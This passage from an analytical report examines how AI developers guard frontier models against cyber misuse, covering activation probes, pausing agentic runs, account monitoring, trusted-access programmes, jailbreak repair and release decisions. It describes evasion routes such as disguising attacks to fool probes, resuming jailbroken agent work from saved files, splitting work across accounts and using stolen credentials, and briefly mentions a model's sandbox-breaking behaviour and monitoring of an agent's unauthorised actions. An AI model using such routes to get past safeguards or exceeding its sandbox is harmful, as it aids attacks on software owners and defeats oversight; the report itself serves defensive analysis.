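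|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, which learns which tokens matter | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Preferred probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
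| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Ten-token windows largely solved the problem of long prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The extra cost matters if a developer has to repeat the training for every new model.

The results in the last column are much less encouraging. The preferred probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them and that an automated grader had confirmed still produced harmful responses. The test wasn't demanding, because each attack was rewritten only once, without feedback from the classifier. If every new version had an independent 42.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried three would get at least one through about 81% of the time. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers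 who adapt.

The fifth row shows why a probe should be judged on false alarms as well as missed attacks. This probe caught over 96% of the disguised attacks but also flagged 44% of long harmless coding prompts. Using it to block requests would make the product useless for programmers. Using it only to trigger a pause would be more tolerable, but the second check would have to review nearly half of these harmless prompts, which would remove much of the saving.

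These figures also depend on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary, non-security traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A developer more worried about misses could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

Combining the probe with Flash gave better results than either alone. The system used the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sent only the uncertain cases to Flash. The best version sent 8% of prompts to Flash. Another version had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the saving is too large to be due to chance.

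Google has since put cyber-misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. But Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on prompts and didn't study whether a probe can flag misuse partway through a response, which OpenAI's pause requires.

### An alarm at step 60

A pause is easiest to understand in a chat, where one response may contain all the harmful content, but in agentic work the harm builds up over many responses. Suppose an attacker has jailbroken an agent and asked it to find an unknown flaw in a company's remote-access software, then build an exploit. The job takes 100 steps, the agent's tools run on the attacker's computer, and the activation classifier first raises an alarm at step 60.

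| Steps | What the agent does | What the attacker has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Reads the code and picks out suspicious parts | Notes on where to look |
| 21–40 | Tests those parts until the program crashes | An input that triggers an unknown flaw |
| 41–59 | Works out the cause and begins the exploit | An explanation of the flaw and some unfinished code |
| 60 | Begins the next part; the system pauses, checks and blocks the response | Any text that arrived before the pause |
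| 61–100 | Would have finished and tested the exploit | Nothing more from this run |

The block stops the agent from delivering a working exploit, which a novice may not be able to build alone. But it can't delete the files on the attacker's computer. A skilled attacker might finish the code by hand or give the notes to another model. An attacker who only needed the agent to find the flaw had it by step 40.

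The attacker could also start a new conversation with the saved files, which would improve the chance of finishing even if the jailbreak is no better than before. If an agent has a 99% chance of passing the safeguards at each step, it has a 37% chance of completing all 100 steps from the beginning, but a 66% chance of completing the remaining 41 from the saved files.

The damage is harder to undo if the agent is working inside someone else's network. If it copied a set of passwords at step 30, blocking step 60 doesn't undo the theft.

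An alarm prevents more when it comes earlier. If each step had an independent 1% chance of triggering one, about 63% of 100-step runs would be interrupted, at about step 42 on average. With a 5% chance per step, nearly all would be, at about step 19 on average. A more sensitive classifier would therefore stop more runs and leave attackers with less finished work.

Published results rarely capture this difference. Cunningham and colleagues counted a recorded attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they note may understate the attackers' success. OpenAI's CyberGym score has a similar weakness, because an agent stopped one step before the answer scores the same as one stopped at the beginning. Reporting the step at which each run ended, and what the agent had produced by then, would be more informative.

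### Whether the pause holds back tool calls

OpenAI says the pause stops streaming to the user, but its description doesn't mention tool calls, through which a jailbroken agent can do harm directly. The description also doesn't specify whether the model keeps generating while the check runs.

Whether pausing a response also stops a tool command may depend on where the tools run. If they run on the user's computer, the command has to reach that computer before it can run, so stopping the stream partway through the command should keep it from running. If they run on the developer's servers, the command doesn't have to pass through the user's stream, so the developer would need a separate rule to hold it back.

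A harmful command might be only a few tokens long, so a probe that averages its scores over several tokens might not flag it until after it has been sent. The developer could avoid this by holding every tool call until the classifier has scored all of it and any second check has finished. This would add little delay, since a command can't run until it is complete anyway.

OpenAI's repaired safeguards stopped its best jailbreak on CyberGym, where the agent makes hundreds of tool calls. But the result doesn't show whether the pause, the ordinary scans or the model's own refusals were responsible.

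### Missed alarms and wrong decisions

The second check limits how many harmful responses the pause can block. If the activation classifier flags 95% of harmful responses and the second check confirms 90% of those, the system blocks 85.5%. A classifier that flagged 99% would raise this to only 89.1%, because the second check would still release one in ten of the harmful responses flagged.

Lowering the threshold also delays legitimate users more. If each check takes two seconds, pausing 5% of the steps in a harmless 100-step run adds about 10 seconds, while pausing 20% adds about 40. Mistaken blocks are a greater concern than the delay. If the second check blocks 1% of the harmless steps it reviews, five pauses give a 5% chance of losing the run, and 20 pauses give an 18% chance. Raising the threshold reduces both problems, but harmful responses that no longer trigger an alarm never reach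 the second check.

UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, though the pause may have stopped other attacks or made the successful ones harder to find. OpenAI reports recall only for the monitoring system as a whole, so its public account doesn't show how much the pause contributed. Running the same attacks with the pause on and off would measure its effect, especially if OpenAI also recorded how far each agent got.

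Harm spread over many ordinary-looking steps is harder to stop by pausing, because there may be no clear signal at any single step. A probe can pick up some of the earlier steps, since the model's activity at step 60 reflects those still in its context. But Google's results suggest this isn't enough. Even with the whole conversation available, its preferred probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which conversations began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns.

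A probe lacks even that context if the attacker splits the work across separate conversations, because the model's activity in one conversation doesn't reflect the others unless the attacker brings earlier work into it.

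## Controls on accounts and access

Classifiers that check one conversation at a time can miss a task that an attacker has split across many conversations. Developers therefore also look at what an account does over days or weeks, and restrict it if the pattern suggests an attack. They loosen the restrictions for users who have proved who they are and what work they do.

### What a series of requests reveals

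Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A single variation may look like an oddly worded question, so the attack is easier to recognize when the requests are examined together. Anthropic adds that its classifiers can detect espionage and data-extortion campaigns only when they can analyze many requests together.

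A weak signal becomes much more useful when a developer counts how often it appears in each account. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and each account sends 100 requests. A classifier flags 5% of the attackers' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. If the developer reviews every account with at least one flag, it catches about 99 attackers but also reviews about 95,000 harmless accounts. If it reviews only accounts with three or more flags, it still catches about 88 attackers and reviews only about 150 harmless accounts.

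In practice, mistaken flags fall mostly on people who work in security, not on harmless users at random as the example assumes. If 10,000 of the accounts belong to defenders who trigger the classifier as often as attackers do, about 8,800 of those defenders will also reach three flags. Counting flags can therefore identify people who do offensive security work, but it can't distinguish those who have permission from those who don't.

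### How OpenAI restricts an account

OpenAI sets risk thresholds for cyber activity. An account that reaches one may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. For dual-use work, OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent or requests that escalate toward harm.

OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or withdraw the most advanced cyber capabilities while leaving the rest of the product available. It suspends or bans accounts in more worrying cases. The milder steps make sense when the evidence is uncertain, because a wrongly suspected researcher loses some answers rather than the whole account and can apply for verification.

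OpenAI's system cards give no figures for the thresholds, which vary between products. Publishing the figures would help attackers stay just below the limit, but without them outsiders can't tell how many attempts an attacker gets before OpenAI responds.

Enforcement is harder when one customer serves many people. A company may build a coding assistant on OpenAI's models and send the requests of 10,000 users through a single account. If one user looks for exploits, restricting the account would also restrict the other 9,999. OpenAI lets such customers attach a safety identifier to their traffic so it can attribute behaviour to one user and restrict only that person. This works if the customer assigns the identifiers honestly. A malicious customer could make one person's requests look like those of many users.

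With GPT-6 Astra, an account's history also affects how the model behaves. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more conservative refusal boundary, which it turns on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. At this setting, OpenAI says, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber work that its standard policy would allow. As part of its work on handling context across conversations, OpenAI has also expanded the context that its monitoring systems consider for these users, which should make it harder for them to escape notice by opening a new chat. These measures apply only once an account looks risky, so a careful attacker starts with the standard refusal policy and monitoring.

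### Thirty days of records

Comparing requests over time requires keeping them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of the same class to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer discards prompts and outputs after processing them. It changed nothing for consumer accounts because Anthropic already kept their data.

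Anthropic relies on monitoring to detect and stop jailbreaks that get past its other safeguards. Monitoring records also help it study a jailbreak and repair the safeguards. A month of recorded attempts could show how the attacker arrived at the technique, while a single blocked request might reveal little about it.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a member of a small approved group may review it, and each access goes into a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Flagged requests can therefore remain available for longer, which helps with slow campaigns. Early steps that looked harmless would still be deleted, so an investigator who discovers a three-month campaign at its end might have only the last month of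 unflagged material.

Retention reduces privacy for every customer it covers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Companies give these models source code, contracts and medical records, and each retained copy could leak. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its internal use. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the policy carried "real costs" with customers.

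### Monitoring when the developer keeps no data

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's policy with a system OpenAI was testing with early customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing safeguards for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately. The new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

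The records still exist, but OpenAI can't open them. Zero-retention customers must set up storage they control, and OpenAI is also developing a version that uses its own storage but lets the customer hold the encryption keys. Automated systems examine the contents and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected risk. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer receives the full alert and may share the underlying material in an appeal.

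Anthropic announced a similar system about two weeks later. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the activity data in its own cloud account, while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer's security team then has to staff the alert queue.

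The two systems give the developer different amounts of information. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials, the bank has a strong reason to act on an alert and can probably recognise the intruder faster than an AI company could. But if the attacker works on the bank's security team, the alert may go to the attacker or a close colleague. OpenAI would still receive a category and a severity level in that case, while Anthropic's announcement describes no equivalent signal to Anthropic.

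Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply, and it may withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. 30-day retention remains the default for all other customers, so the headline on Willing's report overstates the change.

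Anthropic says effective detection requires storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts, so by its own reasoning this temporary exception leaves a gap. The gap may be small if eligible customers are mostly large companies that Anthropic knows well, but those companies' credentials are also attractive to steal.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

When defenders far outnumber attackers and send similar requests, as in the example above, stricter monitoring mostly catches defenders. Trusted access addresses this by giving verified users looser restrictions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of the Daybreak programme.

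Daybreak Blue is for most defenders. It gives them general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards suited to finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to intrusions and testing patches. Daybreak Red is for teams whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red-teaming. It provides models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that refuses fewer high-risk requests.

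Individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak if they do authorised security work. OpenAI verifies their identity, restricts them to approved uses, monitors them and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September 2026, it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password isn't enough. OpenAI is also taking steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions.

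OpenAI's tests show how much Blue unlocks. The figures are the share of tasks that each model completed.

| Task | Sol, default | Sol, Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | Not stated | 100% | Not stated | 100% |
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests, such as exploit chains and authentication bypass | 1.5% | 2.0% | Not stated | 3.5% |

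Blue restores nearly all everyday defensive work but very little of the advanced work in the last row. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0% of those advanced requests, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor. The last row measures willingness to answer more than skill, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber is almost 50 times as capable as Sol.

OpenAI describes Blue's safeguards in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In August it said that Blue removes the system-level guardrails that screen cyber requests for Sol, leaving the model's own refusals to stop the most dangerous work. In its system cards, it says that trusted access keeps both monitoring and blocks on the highest-risk categories in place. If the model's refusals are the main barrier inside Blue, an attacker with a stolen Blue account has fewer safeguards to bypass than an ordinary user.

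Choosing the right users matters even more for Red. It completes 95% of advanced offensive requests, so OpenAI has to rely mainly on who gets access and how closely it monitors them.

OpenAI started more cautiously with Astra. It first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities and planned to widen access through Blue in phases, so even approved defenders could have to wait.

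### Anthropic's partners

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, to trusted partners who were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They belonged to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government. The programme had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

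Two hundred organisations are a small part of the security industry. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability limited to that many "barely moves the needle". The benefit extends beyond the partners if they maintain software that millions of others use, because one fix to a browser protects everyone who installs it. But the limit excludes hospitals, local governments and small companies that need to examine their own systems.

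Anthropic opened other routes to Mythos with the November release of version 5.2. Organisations can now apply for access through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that enterprise customers outside that programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code, watches for changes and tracks repairs. Offering the model through this product may be safer than giving every customer direct access, because the product limits what they can ask the model to do.

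Users without such access have Fable 5.2, which still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, fewer defenders should need special access for ordinary work.

There is some evidence that trusted access makes software safer. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in a statement on the Mythos 5.2 release that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. This account comes from a partner that helped test the model, but it suggests that even heavily examined software has more flaws for the next model to find.

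### Stolen and misused accounts

Verification establishes who applied for access, but someone else may use the account later. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised trusted identities and approved users who exceed their permissions. For example, a legitimate penetration tester might attack a company that never hired them, and the conversation alone could look the same as one about authorised work.

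A single weak login can also expose an organisation with many staff and contractors. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that members of a Discord group got into Claude Mythos Preview by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. The post is second-hand and gives few details, so it is weak evidence about this case.

Anthropic offers firmer, though very general, evidence that account theft happens. In its September announcement, it reported "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over the previous few months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of the cases involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from enterprise customers. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases, the time Anthropic took to detect them or the number of accounts it banned, so it can't show how well the monitoring worked.

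Hardware keys make it harder to steal a login, and a sudden change in an account's behaviour can reveal a theft. Neither measure does much to stop an approved user who turns malicious. To catch such a user, the developer would have to check whether their work matches its stated purpose, perhaps by requiring users to name the systems they have permission to test. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to list the authorised systems and actions, but it presents this as good practice for controlling agents rather than as a check on customers.

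### Work spread across accounts and companies

An attacker can also stay below the thresholds by using many accounts. In the earlier example, someone who sends all 100 requests from one account has an 88% chance of reaching three flags. If the same person spreads the requests evenly over 20 accounts, the chance that any account reaches three flags falls to about 2%. The attacker still triggers five flags on average, but the developer has to recognise that they come from the same person.

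This is why Anthropic wants to compare data across accounts as well as over time. Splitting the work also makes the attack harder. An agent without its earlier context needs notes and files to continue, and someone has to decide how to divide the work. A novice who wanted the model to run the whole operation may not manage that, but an organised group probably could.

Spreading the work across companies is harder to detect because no developer sees the others' records. An attacker could find a flaw with one company's model and develop the exploit with another's, so each company would see only half of the operation. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. If other companies do the same, officials could connect the reports. But Anthropic's commitment covers only patterns it has recognised, and it may not recognise misuse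 when it sees only half of an operation.

### Detection after the harm

Account review can take time to detect a pattern of misuse, and an attacker may finish first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built an exploit for a hardened operating-system kernel in less than 12 hours. If a reviewer reached such a case a day later, the attacker would still have the exploit after the account was banned. The ban could still prevent the next exploit, and records of the work might let the AI developer warn the software's maintainers.

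Faster automated monitoring reduces this delay but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's monitor for Astra's own unauthorised actions runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. Some requests from developers' own software arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check these requests individually, but it can't join them into a complete record of the agent's work or pause the conversation automatically. A misuse monitor would have the same problem with requests it couldn't connect.

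### Models without accounts

None of these controls restricts someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. The developer has no account to suspend and no record to examine, and the user can remove any classifier that came with the model.

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. In a June open letter quoted by The Record, security professionals who opposed the suspension of Fable 5 described Chinese open-weight models as "only months behind the best American models".

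If UK AISI's figure for the lag held, open-weight models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026. They would reach Astra's level between January and April 2027. These dates are rough, because a single release could shorten or lengthen the lag, and models that match on standard tests may still differ on the hardest targets.

Controls on accounts can therefore delay wide access to a given level of skill, but probably not for long. The delay is most useful if defenders use it to fix software. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in one popular operating-system kernel. Those discoveries protect people only after maintainers fix the flaws and users install the updates, and an attacker with an open-weight model may find some of the same flaws before then.

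## Fixing, retesting and deciding whether to release

A developer that receives a jailbreak report has to reproduce the attack, find out which safeguard failed, change that safeguard, check that older attacks still fail, and then let outsiders attack the result. It may also have to decide whether to release the model before all of this work is finished. OpenAI made that decision for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within five months in 2026.

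### The repair cycle

Reproducing a jailbreak can take many attempts because model outputs are partly random, so the same attack may work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds in 20% of attempts, a developer that tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing no successes and may dismiss a real report. The developer would need 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. For the same reason, five failed attempts after a fix are weak evidence that the fix worked.

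The next step is to find the layer that failed. In biosecurity tests in 2025, OpenAI let UK AISI switch off selected safeguards and test parts of the system separately. OpenAI found that persistent experts could get harmful biology answers from GPT-5.5 itself, but that the safety reasoner detected the most serious attacks. Testers of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards encountered "response-blocking issues", which may mean that the system failed to block some responses it had correctly classified as harmful.

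Each kind of failure needs a different repair, and each repair can cause a new problem.

| What went wrong | Usual repair | What the repair may harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model agreed to help | More refusal training | Legitimate answers on similar subjects |
| The fast classifier missed the subject | New training examples or a lower threshold | Speed and cost, because the slower check reads more traffic |
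| The slower check judged the content harmless | New examples or clearer policy wording | Defensive work that resembles the attack |
| The check was right, but the response went out anyway | A software fix | Other products that share the software |
| The policy allowed the request | A stricter policy | Work the developer had meant to permit |

A developer can usually retrain a classifier faster than the model it guards, so urgent repairs tend to start with the classifier, as Anthropic's did after the Amazon report. This doesn't change the model itself, so if another attack gets past the classifier, the model is as likely to comply as it was before.

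After a repair, the developer replays old jailbreaks to check that none of them works again, a practice called regression testing. This testing is also necessary when a new model replaces an old one, because the new one may be worse at refusing. On OpenAI's test of safe cyber behaviour, which uses difficult examples from real traffic, GPT-5.4 scored 96.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 92.8%.

The result of a replay depends on what counts as a successful attack. When OpenAI replayed known cyber jailbreaks on Astra, it reported that none produced a "qualifying" exploit on ExploitBench. An old attack that still got Astra to explain a flaw, without finishing the exploit, might not have counted. The replay should also include harmless requests from defenders, or a developer could pass it by blocking more of the defenders' work.

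### A repair that outsiders couldn't check

Outside testers should attack the repaired system as the final step, but because it comes last, this step is the easiest to skip when a launch is close. With GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking OpenAI's repairs. According to Digital Watch, UK AISI's publication gives the same account as OpenAI.

OpenAI's statement that the launch version blocked verified high-severity jailbreaks covers only its other external campaigns, so it doesn't show whether the repair had stopped the best-documented attack on GPT-5.5 by launch day.

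A system with several layers and many product versions is easy to misconfigure. Testers can catch some mistakes by first sending a few requests that the developer expects the final version to block and a few that the developer expects it to allow. If the results don't match, the testers and the developer aren't looking at the same system, and they can fix that before anyone spends days on an attack. The developer also has to leave enough time before launch for a second round of testing.

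### Closing one attack or a whole class

OpenAI says that before launching GPT-5.6, it fixed all the problems its four private testing firms found. About UK AISI's findings, it says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported", which leaves open whether every repair succeeded. UK AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

A specific jailbreak is one way of exploiting a weakness. Similar jailbreaks, those in the same class, exploit the same weakness. Training a classifier on the reported prompts may teach it to recognize their wording without fixing the weakness. For this reason, the zero that OpenAI reported on CyberGym after its repairs doesn't establish that the weakness is gone.

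A developer can test whether a fix blocks a whole class of jailbreaks by producing many variants of the attack, using half of them for the repair and keeping the other half for the test. If the repaired system blocks 99% of the variants it trained on but only 40% of the others, it has mostly learned the wording of the training variants. The test covers only variants the developer thought of, so outside testers need to try their own.

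The overlap between testers' findings can give a rough estimate of how many classes of jailbreak remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams work independently and find 10 and 8 classes, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, which suggests it finds about 40% of what exists. If its 8 classes are 40% of the total, there are about 20 in all. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 are left. If they had only 1 class in common, the estimate would be 80 in total, with 63 still to find.

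Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It probably underestimates the number of jailbreaks, because testers tend to try the same well-known ideas first, which inflates the overlap. Even so, OpenAI had five outside organisations testing GPT-5.6 and could have reported how often their findings overlapped. A low overlap would have been a reason to delay the release, even if OpenAI had fixed every finding.

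Fixing a class of jailbreaks doesn't end the work. In his talk on UK AISI's findings, Davies said that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

### Three decisions to release

OpenAI applied broadly the same test to all three releases, namely whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For GPT-5.5 and Astra, it says that a report on the safeguards informed its internal Safety Advisory Group. For Astra, the group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided. The published test sets no numerical threshold, such as a minimum search time or a maximum share of tasks that a jailbroken model may complete.

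| | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | GPT-5.6 (9 July) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known at launch | A universal jailbreak had worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied | UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round, including some that worked for long tasks | The model was at the Critical level; OpenAI's staff had found new jailbreaks, but four private firms had found none that met its criteria |
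| Changed | Several safeguard updates after UK AISI's finding | Activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, and repairs aimed at reported jailbreaks | Stronger refusal training, and stricter limits for accounts that look risky |
| Withheld from ordinary users | Large-scale agentic vulnerability research and exploit chaining | The same work | The same work, with advanced cyber access limited at first to a small group of testers |
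| Risk accepted | UK AISI hadn't verified the final safeguards | Testers would probably find similar jailbreaks | Some universal jailbreaks probably still existed |

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported that the model could clearly attack poorly protected networks, but that its ability against well-defended systems was an open question. GPT-5.6 was more capable, but OpenAI still judged that it couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. A successful jailbreak would therefore have given an attacker a model with important limits.

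The US government decided on the initial limits on access to GPT-5.6, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. The model was later released broadly, while UK AISI's warning about similar jailbreaks still applied.

For Astra, OpenAI had to plan for a much more capable attacker. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level and had scaled up tests of its safeguards and security controls. It began releasing the model 27 days later, and says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release during those weeks to strengthen and test protections. It hasn't said how much of that time the four private firms had.

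*OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, noted that the Critical threshold had until then been only theoretical. OpenAI therefore had no earlier release at that level from which to judge how strong the protections needed to be.

The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed on 22 September. OpenAI rated them High instead of Critical and gave them the safeguards it had described for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. UK AISI had repeatedly broken those safeguards. The new models refuse more jailbreak prompts, and OpenAI may have improved the rest of the system since then, but its account of the release doesn't mention a new attempt by UK AISI to break the safeguards.

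### The argument over releasing a breakable model

OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model like its own, and its case for release doesn't depend on ruling them out. It argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. It wants jailbreaks to take "considerable time and effort" to find, and it limits the most sensitive cyber work to verified users.

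Waiting for a perfect result would also leave defenders without the model, while attackers could turn to other companies' models or to open-weight ones.

The barriers are less reassuring when testers get past them in hours. Outsiders without the testers' inside information would probably need longer, but OpenAI's own threat model includes mid-tier nation states. Such a state can employ skilled people for months and needs only one of them to succeed, so barriers that discourage a casual criminal may add little difficulty for a state operation.

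Attacks are also becoming cheaper to carry out. Irregular's tests suggest that each solved challenge cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Astra succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts at Irregular's long attack scenarios, 32 percentage points more than Sol. An attacker who pays more to find a jailbreak may recover that money because the work afterwards is cheaper and more reliable.

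From Sol to Astra, the share of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts that the model failed to refuse fell almost fivefold, while the number of challenges it solved on Irregular's FrontierCyber test rose by a factor of 2.5. The safeguards improved by the larger factor, but that doesn't show that they offset the added capability, because a model that can break into a hardened browser makes possible a kind of harm that a ratio of scores doesn't capture.

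OpenAI also assessed its own work. It wrote the criteria for a serious jailbreak, hired the private testers, judged their findings and made the final decision. It reasonably keeps part of its safeguards report secret because the details could help attackers. But a government institute could read the full report and publish a conclusion without those details.

The public evidence supports the release decision for GPT-5.6 better than the one for Astra, although Astra's safeguards look stronger. OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.6's limited capabilities would limit the harm if a jailbreak got through, but for Astra it had to rely much more on safeguards and restricted access. There is no public assessment by an outside institute of whether those measures hold.

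### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

In July, OpenAI's view that broad access helped defenders more than attackers was based on tests of what its models could do. Those tests don't measure how many flaws defenders fixed because of the models, or how many attacks the models made possible.

Attackers have an advantage because one flaw may be enough. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each. If defenders fix 80 of them, the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls only from nearly 100% to 88%. It falls to 41% when 5 flaws are left and to 10% when only 1 is.

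If both sides use the same model, however, they will probably find many of the same flaws. If the model can find only 10 of the 100, and defenders find and fix those 10 first, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. This is a good argument for giving defenders a head start, but it is weaker if an attacker is more patient or gets a better model before the defenders do.

Fixes also have to reach people's machines, so finding flaws faster helps defenders only as quickly as they can repair and update their systems, while it helps attackers immediately. Digital Watch reports that the UK government is preparing for a possible "vulnerability patch wave", a surge of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. A hospital that needs three months to test and install each update stays exposed for that time, and an attacker can work out the flaw by studying the patch.

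Strict safeguards also reduce the benefit. Before the GPT-5.5 release, outside advisers told OpenAI that much authorised vulnerability research should remain available, provided users work on their own systems, on open-source code or in test labs and produce defensive results such as patches. They thought some advanced work was too sensitive for general release but still important for verified defenders. With Astra, much of the benefit to professionals has to come through Daybreak, which OpenAI opened slowly.

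The balance therefore depends more on how soon defenders get the model and how quickly they can patch than on who has it. Nobody has published a measurement of the overall effect. OpenAI's conclusion was plausible for GPT-5.6, but its reasoning supports that conclusion less well for a model that can attack hardened targets.

### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Only a few organisations test models before launch, so developers also need to hear from people who find jailbreaks later. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. These figures describe the wider industry rather than the leading developers in particular.

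Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI have encouraged developers to borrow practices from ordinary software security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought the bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help. Professional Security reports that they also proposed principles for running bounty and disclosure programmes, based partly on UK AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest.

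In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research organisation MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue that the present system for reporting jailbreaks is broken. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete reporting routes, and that both companies' bounties for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement. Under those terms, a researcher needs the developer's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one the developer has already fixed. It is unclear whether the researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

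Companies can also be slow to respond to reports. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it explains xAI's silence.

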